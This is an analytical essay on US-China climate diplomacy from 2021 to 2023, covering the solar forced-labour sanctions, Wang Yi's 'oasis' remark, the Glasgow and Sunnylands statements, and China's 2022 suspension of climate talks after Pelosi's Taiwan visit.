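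A week later, Biden hosted a summit of world leaders at which the United States promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 50–52 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. China said it would limit the growth of its coal consumption through 2025 and reduce consumption in the following five years, as HKUST's *In brokering US-China climate cooperation, Xie Zhenhua and John Kerry* recounts. Neither government made its pledge conditional on the other's.

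### Solar panels and forced labour

Solar panels were the hardest case for separation because they mattered to both climate and human rights. China made 80 percent of the world's panels in 2019, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute. Chinese firms used coal power in Xinjiang to make polysilicon, the refined silicon in most panels. CNAS estimated that this gave a Chinese panel about double the carbon footprint of a similar European one.

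On May 12 Kerry told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the administration was considering sanctions over forced labour in the industry, according to PBS's *House Foreign Affairs Committee holds hearing on climate change* (2021). The committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized* quotes its senior Republican, Michael McCaul, telling Kerry that he could try to compartmentalize the two issues but that they were "intertwined" in the supply chain. Kerry answered, "You're absolutely correct. It is a problem."

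On June 24, US Customs and Border Protection ordered ports to detain silica products from Hoshine Silicon Industry, a company in Xinjiang, and anything made from them, including polysilicon. The same day, the Commerce Department restricted exports to a Hoshine affiliate and four other companies in the region, according to DLA Piper's *Impact on the US solar, silicon and related industries* (2021). Customs investigators had found threats against workers and limits on their movement at Hoshine, both signs of forced labour, according to Human Trafficking Search's *Withhold Release Order on Silica-Based Products Made by Forced Labor in Xinjiang* (2021). China denied that its solar industry used forced labour.

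Direct imports of the products had totaled only about $6 million in two and a half years, according to CM Trade Law's *CBP Issues Withhold Release Order (WRO) on Certain Silica-Based Products* (2021). But the order also applied to other companies' panels that contained Hoshine's silica, so it could affect far more trade.

Pershing was right that negotiators could leave forced labour off the agenda of a climate meeting, but the two issues were linked in substance because negotiators could not stop the customs order from affecting the supply of solar panels. If the United States detained the panels, American buyers might pay more or wait longer for clean power, and if it let them in, those buyers might be paying for forced labour.

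### The oasis remark

Kerry returned to China at the end of August for a second round of talks with Xie, this time in Tianjin. On September 1, at his own request, he spoke by video link with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Kerry had not met Wang during the April visit, and CNN considered Wang's involvement a worrying change because it brought foreign policy into the climate talks.

According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship. He said that if the oasis is "all surrounded by deserts, then sooner or later ...". He added that climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations".

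Translations of the remark differ in meaning. The Reuters report *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway, 2021) omits the "if" and states that a desert surrounds the oasis, which "could be desertified very soon". "Could" is less certain than the ministry's "will", but "very soon" is much more urgent than its "sooner or later". Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 2 September 2021* (2021), which cites the official Chinese transcript, also has "sooner or later", so the ministry's timing is probably more accurate. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) reported the accompanying sentence as saying that cooperation "cannot sustain without an improved bilateral relationship". By that wording, cooperation could continue for a while in a bad relationship, whereas "cannot be divorced" might mean that cooperation and the relationship always improve or worsen together.

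China's demands went well beyond climate. According to the ministry, Wang wanted the United States to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, to stop "containing and suppressing China all over the world", and to respond to China's "two lists" and "three bottom lines". The Washington Examiner's *John Kerry echoes China’s argument that human rights sanctions threaten climate talks* reports that Chinese officials had drafted the lists for Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state. One list covered American "wrongdoings" that had to stop, and the bottom lines included an end to US condemnation of China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

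The most specific complaint Kerry heard was that the United States was asking China to do more about climate change while American sanctions made Chinese solar panels harder to sell. Kerry's authority covered only climate, so he could only say he would pass this on to Washington. In *Climate crisis*, an analysis for the South China Morning Post, Shi concluded that China saw climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain and that this left Kerry in an almost impossible position. The bargain was also very vague. Wang did not publicly offer a specific emissions cut in return for a specific American concession, which a government that wanted a quick trade might have done.

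According to Stanway, Kerry told reporters the next day that he had called climate neither ideological nor partisan, and "not a geostrategic weapon". He also urged China to take further steps to reduce emissions, according to the State Department's account, which Stanway also quotes. The Chinese account does not record Kerry saying anything like this to Wang. In that account, he spoke of mutual respect and said that climate cooperation could create opportunities to address other difficulties in the relationship, which was closer to Wang's view that the issues were connected. The Tianjin talks ended without a joint statement.

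### The Glasgow Declaration as a test

Wang argued that climate cooperation needs political trust between the governments and that American policy was destroying that trust, so the cooperation could not last. An early test came on November 10, ten weeks after the video meeting, when Kerry and Xie announced a joint declaration at the Glasgow conference. AP's *U.S. and China agree to framework to tackle climate issues* (2021) reports that they announced it in separate news conferences. The news surprised many of those present, and The Phnom Penh Post's *Beijing, Washington ink joint climate declaration* (2021) says the media had about an hour's notice.

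The *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) set out plans for a working group that would meet regularly and a meeting in the first half of 2022 on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from coal mines, gas pipelines, farms and landfills. China intended to write a national methane plan, and both countries intended to submit their 2035 climate targets in 2025. Most of the joint items used the verb "intend", as the 2014 announcement had. China said it "will" phase down coal consumption from 2026 to 2030, but it had already promised this in April. Legal Planet's *Making Sense of the US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration* (2021) pointed out that China also stayed out of a wider international pledge to cut methane emissions by 30 percent from the 2020 level by 2030. Zakaria's *Can we compete with China and also save the planet?* (2021) called the declaration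 "a very small step" that lacked the specific targets of 2014.

The declaration is evidence against the premise that climate cooperation needs political trust, at least for modest agreements. The two governments had little trust in each other that autumn and still agreed on a text. It required little trust because neither country would lose much if the other failed to do what it "intended". Kerry and Xie also had a working relationship, having held more than 20 virtual meetings by the Asia Society's count.

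A weaker version of the premise, that ambitious cooperation needs trust, remains plausible. Edmund Downie, an energy policy researcher at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief in September that tensions between the countries "put a ceiling on the results" of their climate talks. The Glasgow declaration fits that description, since it included research and exchanges of information but no new numerical targets. However, the targets the two governments agreed on in 2014, when relations were better, also mostly repeated existing plans. Distrust may therefore be only part of the reason the declaration was modest.

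The premise that American policy was destroying trust is partly true. At Tianjin, Chinese officials repeatedly raised the solar sanctions and US criticism over human rights. But America's record on climate was another reason for their distrust. CNN reported that many in Beijing pointed to the climate law that Obama never got through Congress and to Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Lifting the sanctions would not have assured China that the next president would keep Biden's promises.

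Washington did little between September and November to repair the relationship on Wang's terms. The customs order on Hoshine stayed in force, and in mid-September the United States formed a security alliance with Britain and Australia that included help with nuclear-powered submarines. Washington did show a few signs of a softer tone. According to *Advocates fear US weighing climate vs human rights on China* (2021), an Associated Press report republished by MarketBeat, the White House statement on Biden's September 9 call with Xi did not mention human rights. Advocates for the Uyghurs suspected that the administration was also quietly obstructing a bill against forced labour. If Beijing hoped to stop the bill by cooperating at Glasgow, it failed. Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act that December, according to USIP, a US government-funded institute.

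The declaration refuted the claim that China would sign nothing until relations improved, but it came after only ten weeks and so couldn't refute the weaker prediction that climate cooperation would end "sooner or later". China Policy's *US and China issue joint declaration on climate change at COP26* (2021) went too far in treating the declaration as a sign that climate might be a standalone issue after all. The Glasgow conference gave both governments an unusual reason to cooperate, because other countries could have blamed them if it failed. A better test was whether the new working group and the methane meeting would survive after the conference.

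China also took national action without waiting for better relations. Before the Tianjin talks, American officials had reportedly planned to press China to stop financing coal plants abroad. Later in September, Xi announced at the UN that China would build no more of them. Li thought this showed the value of talking, because without international engagement China would have been in no hurry to give up a profitable business. But Downie had said three weeks earlier that such a ban would formalize "what's already happening", since China had funded no new foreign coal plants that year. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of American influence, but better evidence that Beijing was not withholding all climate action until Washington met its demands.

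### A forecast or a threat

Wang's remark can be read as a forecast that cooperation will decay or as a threat to end it. If it is a forecast, cooperation will decay whether or not Wang wants it to, as sand covers an oasis. Officials who spend their days in disputes may stop returning calls, ministries may stop sharing data, and each joint text may contain less than the last. If it is a threat, China itself will end cooperation unless the United States changes its behaviour.

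Wang's desert image was a forecast, but the rest of the meeting sounded more like a threat. He told Kerry that "the ball now is in the U.S. court" and referred him to a list of demands. In his April remark about Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, he had used no natural imagery and said what China would not do. Bonnie Glaser, an Asia specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told the Associated Press that China was using climate as a "point of leverage" to get the United States to back off policies Beijing disliked.

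If Wang was forecasting decay, climate cooperation should weaken gradually as relations worsen. If he was making a threat, cooperation could continue almost normally until the United States did something Beijing particularly wanted to punish, then stop suddenly. The Glasgow Declaration fits the forecast poorly, because cooperation grew stronger while relations stayed bad. It is compatible with a threat, because governments do not have to carry out threats at the first opportunity. The abrupt suspension of August 2022 also fits a threat better.

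The distinction between a forecast and a threat is less clear when the person making the forecast can influence the outcome. Wang Yi, as China's foreign minister, could help decide whether the climate talks continued, so a sincere belief that they would fail might have led him to end them. American officials could respond to a forecast by protecting the talks from neglect, for example by setting meeting dates and funding joint projects. Those precautions would do little against a threat, because Beijing could cancel the meetings.

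### What a suspension costs each side

A threat to end talks works best against a government that wants them more than the other side does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the government that suspends the talks, the sender, gains 6 units in total, perhaps through a concession from its partner. Each month without talks, the sender loses 1 unit and the partner loses 4, because the partner wants the talks more.

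The sender can keep up the suspension for six months before its losses equal its gain, and in that time the partner loses 24. If the partner used the same tactic for the same gain, its losses would equal that gain after a month and a half, and the original sender would have lost 1.5.

| Who suspends the talks | Own cost per month | Longest suspension that pays | Other side's loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
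| **The side that wants them less** | 1 | 6 months | 24 |
| **The side that wants them more** | 4 | 1.5 months | 1.5 |

Now suppose the partner would lose 10 by making the concession. It loses that much in two and a half months without talks, so if it expects the suspension to last longer, it does better to concede at once. The sender knows this, so it has good reason to suspend the talks or merely threaten to.

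The sender's beliefs about the partner's losses matter as much as the losses themselves. If the sender thought the partner lost only 1 a month, it would expect the partner to accept a loss of 6 over half a year rather than make a concession worth 10, and it would see no point in a suspension. A government is therefore most vulnerable to a suspension when everyone knows how much it wants the talks. Kerry had made this plain in July, when he called cooperation the only escape from the world's "mutual suicide pact". Glaser told the Associated Press that the Chinese believed the United States needed their cooperation more than they needed America's.

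The exposed side can protect itself by refusing to make any concession. A government that gives in once may face the same demand again, and with three concessions at 10 each it would lose 30, more than the 24 it loses by waiting. If the sender believes the refusal is firm, it expects to gain nothing and to lose 1 a month. Kerry's statement that other issues would "never be traded" for climate was such a refusal, and it made sense for a government in Washington's position. But refusing gives no protection if the sender gains from the suspension itself. Beijing might want to show its own public, or other governments, that crossing it over Taiwan has consequences, and it could do so whatever Washington said about concessions.

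Each side's actual losses from a suspension may also have been less unequal than the example assumes. Alex Wang, a law professor at UCLA, told Stanway that Chinese leaders had long said they acted on climate because it benefited China. If so, he argued, tensions with the United States should not slow that action. Washington would then lose only what the talks added to Chinese policy, which may have been fairly little. China also had something to lose. The Asia Society thought that Xi valued a reputation as a climate leader, which would have suffered if China had abandoned the talks just before a UN climate conference. If China lost 3 units instead of 1 for each month without talks, a suspension would be worthwhile for only two months. That may be one reason Beijing signed at Glasgow, though its private calculations are unknown.

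### The case for competition

Some Americans thought Washington should stop asking for cooperation altogether. The best-known version of this argument was *Competition with China Can Save the Planet* (Erickson and Collins 2021), published in Foreign Affairs. Andrew Erickson taught strategy at the US Naval War College, and Gabriel Collins studied energy policy at Rice University. They thought Beijing saw American eagerness as an opportunity. Countries that seek China's cooperation are "supplicants", they wrote, who must make concessions first and may get little in return. They cited a February call with China's vice premier in which the European Union's climate chief reportedly avoided both human rights and the EU's planned carbon border tax.

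Erickson and Collins did not believe talks would change China's use of coal. China burned more than four billion tons a year, about half the world's total. Its coal-fired generating capacity grew by about 30 gigawatts in 2020, while capacity in the rest of the world fell by 17 gigawatts. Nearly 200 gigawatts more were under construction or planned, and coal plants often run for 40 years.

Collins and Erickson proposed that the United States and other industrialized democracies jointly tax goods according to the emissions from making them. Chinese steel made with coal would become more expensive than cleaner steel from elsewhere, and China's exporters would lose sales. The Communist Party depends on economic growth for its legitimacy, so they thought it would have to cut China's coal use. Their longer report, *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, came out a week after the oasis remark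 and left room for engagement if China negotiated in good faith.

This strategy also rejects compartmentalization, but Washington does the linking. It resembles Scott Barrett's proposal to use trade sanctions against free riders. The earlier example of two countries deciding whether to cut emissions shows its appeal. If B cuts its emissions, A gets 6 by not cutting and 2 by cutting. A border tax that costs A more than 4 makes cutting the better choice, so B doesn't need to trust or persuade A.

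Sam Geall, Rebecca Peters and Byford Tsang, three analysts at British research institutes, replied in Foreign Affairs that July. They agreed that China had to burn less coal but thought confrontation would not achieve this. They cited the 2009 Copenhagen conference, where Western governments had assumed they could push China into a last-minute deal. That example is less clear than they suggest, because Obama did get two concessions from China in the final hours, though no treaty. They also noted that the United States and Europe had produced almost half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, and China 12 percent. Poorer countries might therefore see an American campaign against China as an attempt to escape responsibility.

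Li disputed the claim that China was using climate talks to extract concessions. He asked what Beijing had received from Washington for ending its coal projects abroad, ratifying the Kigali amendment or promising carbon neutrality. He had a point, since there is no record of an American concession in return. Erickson and Collins could answer that China's pledges required little of it or were a long way off. But if China made even easy pledges without getting anything in return, it wasn't bargaining very hard.

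A contributor to ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Approach Climate Diplomacy with China?* suggested a milder form of competition, in which the two countries would race to develop clean energy and finance it abroad. This could lower emissions even if the two governments were not speaking, but it would not punish China for burning coal and could lead to more disputes over solar panels.

The competition strategy had a practical weakness, partly acknowledged in its discussion of the need for bipartisan support at home. In the example, the tax changes A's decision only if B is cutting its own emissions. A country that taxed the carbon in foreign steel but not in its own would just be protecting its steelmakers. The United States had no national price on carbon in 2021, so it was open to the charge of protectionism.

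## August 2022 to mid-2023: China suspends the climate talks

Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on August 2, 2022, the highest-ranking American official to visit in 25 years. She addressed Taiwan's parliament and met President Tsai Ing-wen (Janes, 2022). China, which claims the island as its own territory, had warned Washington several times against the visit. It responded with bans on trade with Taiwan and military exercises in the surrounding waters. Some Chinese missiles flew over the island, and Japan protested that five had landed in its exclusive economic zone (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*, 2022).

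On August 5, Beijing announced eight countermeasures against the United States itself (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

| Subject | Verb | What China halted |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | Cancelled | Talks between theater commanders; defense policy coordination talks; meetings on military safety at sea |
| **Law enforcement and migration** | Suspended | Repatriation of illegal immigrants; legal assistance in criminal cases; work against transnational crime; counternarcotics |
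| **Climate** | Suspended | Talks on climate change |

Knickmeyer and colleagues noted that China did not interrupt economic talks, in which it hoped to persuade Biden to lift Trump's tariffs. The White House said some military channels also stayed open.

China's response was much broader than in 2014, when it answered the hacking indictment by closing only the cyber group. John Podesta, Obama's former climate adviser, told E&E News that climate work had paused before, but less formally. This time Beijing announced the pause publicly, as retaliation over a subject unrelated to emissions.

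### Cancelled and suspended

The ministry's Chinese original also uses two different words, one for the three military items and another for the remaining five. *ITOW*, published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, prints the Chinese text. Yao Lixia, an energy researcher in Singapore, told S&P Global (2022) that "suspension" implied the climate talks would probably resume.

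The choice of verbs may also simply reflect ordinary usage. In the Chinese text the military items are particular events, such as a phone call between commanders and a working meeting of defense officials, and "cancel" is the usual verb for a meeting, as "suspend" is for cooperation. A government that cancels this year's meeting can still hold one next year, so the verbs alone are weak evidence of Beijing's plans. Later events fit Yao's reading, since formal climate talks resumed within four months, while China's defense minister was still refusing an American call in February 2023.

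China's announcement gave a grievance but no condition for ending the measures. Unlike country A in the earlier example, which could return the fishing boat, Washington could not undo the visit.

### What stopped and what continued

The main loss was the working group that Kerry and Xie had announced at Glasgow. After months of preparation, officials and experts were due to hold their first formal meeting in September, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi’s Taiwan visit*. They planned to discuss methane, clean electricity, action by cities, the circular economy (reusing materials instead of throwing them away) and probably forests. Methane, electricity and forests were thought to be American priorities, while China had pushed for cities.

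Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society, who had lobbied for the group, thought its value lay in the technical specialists who would lead much of the work. They could show each other how to cut methane leaks or get more electric cars on the road, with practical benefits for both sides. But the group had not met in the nine months between Glasgow and Pelosi's visit, so her visit cannot explain that delay.

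The scope of the suspension was unclear outside the Chinese government. Mo Zhengchun, of a Chinese policy institute, told S&P Global that it might cover only conversations between Kerry and Xie, or extend to universities and research institutes. The South China Morning Post's *Suspension of China-US climate talks clouds prospects for joint research, academics say* reports that Yang Yang, a climate scientist in Nanjing, worried he would have fewer chances to work with Americans, though he said collaboration with institutions tied to the US government had already been restricted.

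China stayed in the UN negotiations, and Kerry and Xie kept in touch, though accounts of how much differ. In November Xie said that unofficial exchanges had never been interrupted (S&P Global, 2022). According to Air Freight News' *US, China meet for climate talks as Xie says door is open*, a Bloomberg report, he counted eight e-mails between himself and Kerry during the freeze, or about one every twelve days. Kerry had earlier described sending texts and e-mails that went unanswered, the report adds. Xie also took credit in it for resuming the private talks, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that unofficial exchanges had never stopped.

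Kerry told the Financial Times in late August that he and Xie were "solid friends" but that the order to suspend the talks had come "from the highest level", according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*. Their friendship was not enough to keep the talks going once Xi or those around him had decided to stop them.

### Two justifications

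CGTN's *China's suspension of climate change talks with U.S. is a legitimate countermeasure* reports that Wang Wenbin, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, argued that Pelosi had undermined the "political foundation" of the relationship and that the United States must therefore bear the consequences. A climate expert whom Hou quoted anonymously in *China suspends climate talks with US* (2022) called it "unimaginable" that two countries could cooperate once they had become enemies without political trust. Wang Yi's oasis remark rested on the same premise, which now served as a reason for suspending the talks.

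Wang Wenbin also made two complaints unrelated to Taiwan, that American sanctions were hurting Chinese solar companies and that the US Supreme Court had just limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power over greenhouse gases. Mo developed the first complaint further, saying China believed that the United States did not treat climate as a standalone issue either, because it increasingly tied its climate plans to trade and national security. The solar restrictions supported his point. The court ruling was a weaker justification for suspending the talks, because it gave Beijing a reason to doubt American promises but not an obvious reason to stop discussing them.

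Beijing also held the whole American government responsible for Pelosi's visit, which the president had no power to forbid. She led the House of Representatives, part of a separate branch of government, and Kerry had no control over her travel either. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that a responsible country would have stopped her.

Kerry replied that the suspension "punishes the world, particularly the developing world". Xie responded that the United States was "fully responsible", according to Caixin's *China’s Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing’s Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022). Zhang Jianyu, who ran a Chinese institute for green development, told China Daily that Kerry's argument was deceptive because China had consistently supported developing countries.

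Kerry's argument holds only if the talks would have reduced emissions or helped poor countries in some other way. Poor countries had much to lose from a warmer climate, and floods in Pakistan that year had displaced millions of people. But the 2014 targets and the Glasgow Declaration had mostly restated existing plans. Kerry himself told the Financial Times that China had "generally speaking, outperformed its commitments", so it may not have needed much persuading.

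The two countries were also not natural partners on who should pay for the damage from climate disasters, the question that mattered most to poorer governments that autumn. The European Union wanted China to contribute to a fund. Xie insisted to reporters that developed countries had the duty to pay and that China was still a developing country (AFP, *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks*, 2022).

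China's position had a similar weakness. Officials and experts in Beijing insisted that the suspension would not affect China's domestic targets or its work at the UN. If that was true, the world lost little, but the suspension could hurt Washington only because Washington valued the talks themselves.

### The meeting in Bali

Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, on November 14, their first meeting in person since Biden took office. COP27, that year's UN climate conference, was in its second week in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. The presidents issued no joint statement, and their governments' accounts differ on what the two men agreed about climate.

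The White House (2022) listed climate change among the problems on which the two countries had to work together, and said the leaders would "empower key senior officials" to continue that work. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains a narrower promise that the two countries would work jointly for the success of COP27. S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) pointed out that China had not explicitly agreed to restart official talks outside the conference.

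The envoys had already met informally at least three times in Egypt, according to the New York Times story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*. On November 16 Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that formal talks had restarted, and on November 19 Xie said the talks would continue after the conference, including in person. The suspension had lasted 101 days, from the countermeasures to the Bali meeting.

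Washington does not seem to have made a new concession in return, since neither government's account records one. In the American account, Biden said that the one China policy had not changed and objected to China's "coercive and increasingly aggressive" actions toward Taiwan. In the Chinese account, Xi called Taiwan the "first red line" in the relationship, and Biden said he did not support Taiwan's independence, an assurance he had given many times before, according to the same account.

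The resumption weakens Beijing's justification for suspending the talks. If Pelosi's visit had destroyed the basis for cooperation, something should have restored it, but the dispute over Taiwan was much the same in November as in August. Xi's own position had changed. In August he was approaching a Communist Party congress at which he expected a third term as leader, and the party was stoking nationalism while the economy stumbled. By the time he met Biden, he had his third term and less need to look unyielding. The timing suggests that this change explains the quick return to talks better than a sudden recovery of trust does.

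### The balloon and the unanswered call

Kerry and Xie spoke by video on January 11, 2023, about carrying out what their presidents had agreed in Bali, and arranged to talk again (Hou 2023, *Climate change envoys for China, US hold talks*). Three weeks later, a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, while China expressed regret and said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course.

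This time Washington called off a meeting because of a dispute. On February 3 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, postponed the trip to Beijing that the presidents had agreed on in Bali. It would have been the first by a secretary of state in five years. Levine and Freeman (2023) thought the balloon had spoiled an opportunity to resume cooperation on shared interests.

The next day an American fighter jet shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, the Pentagon told CNN (2023). The two governments had a special hotline for such moments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman said China had refused the call because the American action had not created "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue between the two militaries,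 The Washington Times (2023) reported.

The Pentagon wanted to use the crisis line when tensions rose, but the Chinese ministry treated tension as a reason not to use it. The ministry's position resembles Wang Yi's view that climate cooperation requires good relations first. That view harms a crisis line more than climate talks, because officials can discuss methane three months late, but a call about an aircraft or a ship may be useless by the next morning.

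The climate talks slowed after the balloon incident, but China did not suspend them over it. In March Kerry told Axios (2023) that his work with China had stalled because climate had become "mixed up" with the other tensions. He said the Chinese had "kind of pulled back a little bit" because they felt Americans did nothing but bash them. He had last spoken to Xie about a month earlier.

Xie's illness caused part of this silence. Kerry later told Foreign Policy magazine that Xie had suffered "something of a stroke" in January and could not work for about a month and a half, according to Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks*. The envoys spoke again in the second half of April, when Xie invited Kerry to China. By then Taiwan's president had met Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, but Beijing had not broken off contact.

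Kerry still had no date for his visit in June. He told Reuters in *China-U.S. climate partnership vital despite differences, Kerry says* (2023) that he was anxious to discuss the timing with Blinken, who had reached Beijing after the balloon delayed his trip by about four and a half months. Kerry went in July, a month after Blinken. No date had been fixed for Kerry's visit before February, so the length of his delay is uncertain, but it was probably a few months at most, and Xie's illness accounts for some of it.

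August 2022 had looked like Wang Yi's threat carried out, but the spring of 2023 looked more like the decay he had forecast. There was no order to stop, but there were fewer calls, and a visit that everyone favoured had not been scheduled.

### What the suspension cost

The suspension most clearly harmed the bilateral channel. Formal talks stopped for 101 days, and contact was slow for much of the following half-year. The working group due to meet in September 2022 did not start until January 2024, about sixteen months late, when it held its first session by video, according to Argus Media's *China, US launch climate action working group*.

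The effect on concrete results is harder to judge. The two governments issued no joint climate text for two years after Glasgow. Li Shuo of Greenpeace had warned that the break would make COP27 more turbulent. At the conference, developing countries won a fund for the victims of climate disasters, but the main agreement contained nothing on winding down fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP27* (2022).

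At Glasgow, a joint declaration by the United States and China had helped the negotiations along near the end. In Egypt, the two countries resumed formal talks only a few days before the summit closed, which left little time for a similar effort. An earlier start might have helped, but nearly 200 governments had to accept the text. China also had reasons to resist a promise on fossil fuels, since coal supplied about 65 percent of its electricity.

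There is almost no sign that the suspension slowed national climate action. Two days after China announced it, the US Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, which offered $369 billion for climate and energy. The House passed it on August 12.

China's climate performance that summer was mixed, but the suspension does not explain it. Coal use neared an all-time high in August because heatwaves and drought had strained the power supply. At the same time, China was investing more than twice as much as the United States in clean energy, according to BloombergNEF figures cited by E&E News. The 101-day suspension was also too short to show much effect. Power plants take years to plan and build, so a slowdown that began in August 2022 might not have appeared in emissions until much later.

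Methane is the most plausible exception. Joanna Lewis, who studies Chinese energy policy at Georgetown University, told Deccan Herald that the break endangered technical cooperation on methane in particular. China was due to announce its national methane plan in 2022 but still had not done so in May 2023, when Kerry suggested that the United States might be able to help (Ratz, Marsh and Volcovici, 2023, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry says China has invited him for talks*). The cancelled September meeting might have sped up the plan. But China was worried about its energy supply that year, and much of its methane comes from coal mines, so officials had a domestic reason to wait.

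### Why Beijing chose climate

One explanation is that China lost little by suspending the climate talks, which mattered a great deal to Washington. Lewis said that Beijing had been looking for a signal that would "actually sting". Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* notes that climate and counternarcotics were both priorities for Biden, who wanted China to do more about the opioid fentanyl. The suspension came less than 100 days before COP27, which increased its effect. Kerry had also openly shown how much Washington wanted the talks, which gave Beijing the same kind of leverage as in the earlier bargaining example.

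China may even have gained from suspending the climate talks. In *China's Climate Cutoff*, Revkin called the move "an artful dodge" that spared Beijing from discussing its surge in approvals of coal-fired power plants. China's decision not to suspend trade talks is better evidence, because it can be checked against what each side wanted. Beijing kept the talks that might bring it lower tariffs and gave up talks in which the Americans were making most of the requests.

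China had little to lose by suspending the climate talks, but that cannot fully explain the decision, because it also cancelled military meetings that reduced the risk of accidents for its own ships and aircraft. It seems to have chosen mainly contacts that Washington valued, including some that were useful to China as well. The climate suspension also created a problem for Beijing, which had to spend part of August denying that it was harming poor countries, whose support it wanted at the UN. That accusation would have been harder to answer if Xie had refused to negotiate at COP27. Xie was meeting Kerry informally before the presidents reached Bali, and the only climate promise in China's account of Bali concerned the success of COP27. Concern for China's reputation may have helped keep the suspension short.

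It is less clear what Beijing gained from suspending the talks. The best candidate is McCarthy's decision to meet Tsai in California, his home state, in April 2023 instead of following Pelosi to Taiwan. Woodroofe thought this made the meeting less provocative to China. If Beijing's response in 2022 influenced that decision, the missiles over Taiwan are a more likely reason than the loss of a meeting on methane.

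## 2023 and 2024: the Sunnylands statement and the working group

Kerry visited Beijing from July 16 to 19, 2023, eight months after the presidents' meeting in Bali reopened the climate talks. He spent a twelve-hour day with Xie, according to the Press Herald. He also met Premier Li Qiang, Vice President Han Zheng and Wang Yi. *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the trip aimed to increase diplomatic contact between the governments generally and to make progress on climate.

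The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Kerry told Han climate should be a "free-standing" challenge, much as he had called it "standalone" in January 2021. Beijing also kept its position that the issue could not be compartmentalized, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Beijing and Washington Look for Common Ground on Climate*. Kerry admitted to reporters that the two sides were still dealing with political "externalities", including Taiwan.

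While Kerry was in the city, Xi spoke to a national conference on environmental protection. He told officials that China's commitments were "unswerving" but that China itself had to determine the "manner, pace and intensity" of its efforts, Dang reported in the South China Morning Post. Li Shuo of Greenpeace thought the timing was not a coincidence. Under the Paris Agreement every country sets its own target, so Xi was claiming a right that China already had. But his speech also made it awkward for Xie to accept anything that looked like an American request, and any joint text would have to present China's promises as its own choice.

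The visit produced no joint document, and experts cautiously called it a "small win", according to Climate Home News. It did set an agenda. Kerry said in an interview published by the Daily Maverick (2023) that officials would discuss how renewable power could replace coal, how to cut methane and other gases, and what the two countries' 2035 targets should contain. All three subjects reappeared in the joint statement four months later.

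### The terms of the statement

Kerry and Xie met again from November 4 to 7 at Sunnylands, the California estate where Obama and Xi had agreed on HFCs ten years earlier. By then China had released the national methane plan it was due to announce in 2022. The governments published the envoys' statement on November 14, the day before Biden and Xi held a summit near San Francisco. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to open official talks on AI.

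In the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis*, Kerry and Xie (2023) agreed to start the working group they had announced at Glasgow two years earlier. The two envoys would lead the group, which would cover energy, methane, the circular economy, action by provinces and cities, and deforestation. It would also evaluate whether the governments were carrying out the statement and the two joint texts of 2021. Most earlier announcements had not assigned this task to anyone.

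The most important new promise concerned the 2035 climate targets, which both countries were due to submit in 2025. The envoys wrote that these "will be economy-wide" and "include all greenhouse gases", which was firmer than the "intends" of 2014. China emits more methane than any other country, but its earlier targets under the Paris Agreement had left the gas out. The World Resources Institute's *US and China Resume Climate Cooperation Ahead of Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) called the change a "major step", though the promise did not specify how far China would cut its emissions. The statement's paragraph on methane was looser. S&P Global's *US, China to collaborate on large-scale CCUS projects* (2023) reported that both countries had agreed to methane reduction targets, but the envoys had written "actions/targets", so a list of measures without a number might be enough.

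The statement's only specific new target was for carbon capture. Each country would "aim to advance" at least five large projects by 2030 to capture carbon dioxide from industry and power stations and store or use it. A government could advance a project without finishing it, and the World Resources Institute expected the technology to supply only a very small share of the emission cuts the world needed.

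On energy, the two countries supported the goal of tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, which the G20 had already endorsed, but did not promise to triple their own. They intended to build renewables at home fast enough to speed up the replacement of coal, oil and gas in power generation, and therefore to "anticipate post-peaking meaningful absolute power sector emission reduction" before 2030. China had previously pledged only that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030. For its power station emissions to fall meaningfully by then, they would have to peak some years earlier. Li noted in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* that China had never before been willing to discuss openly what would happen after a peak.

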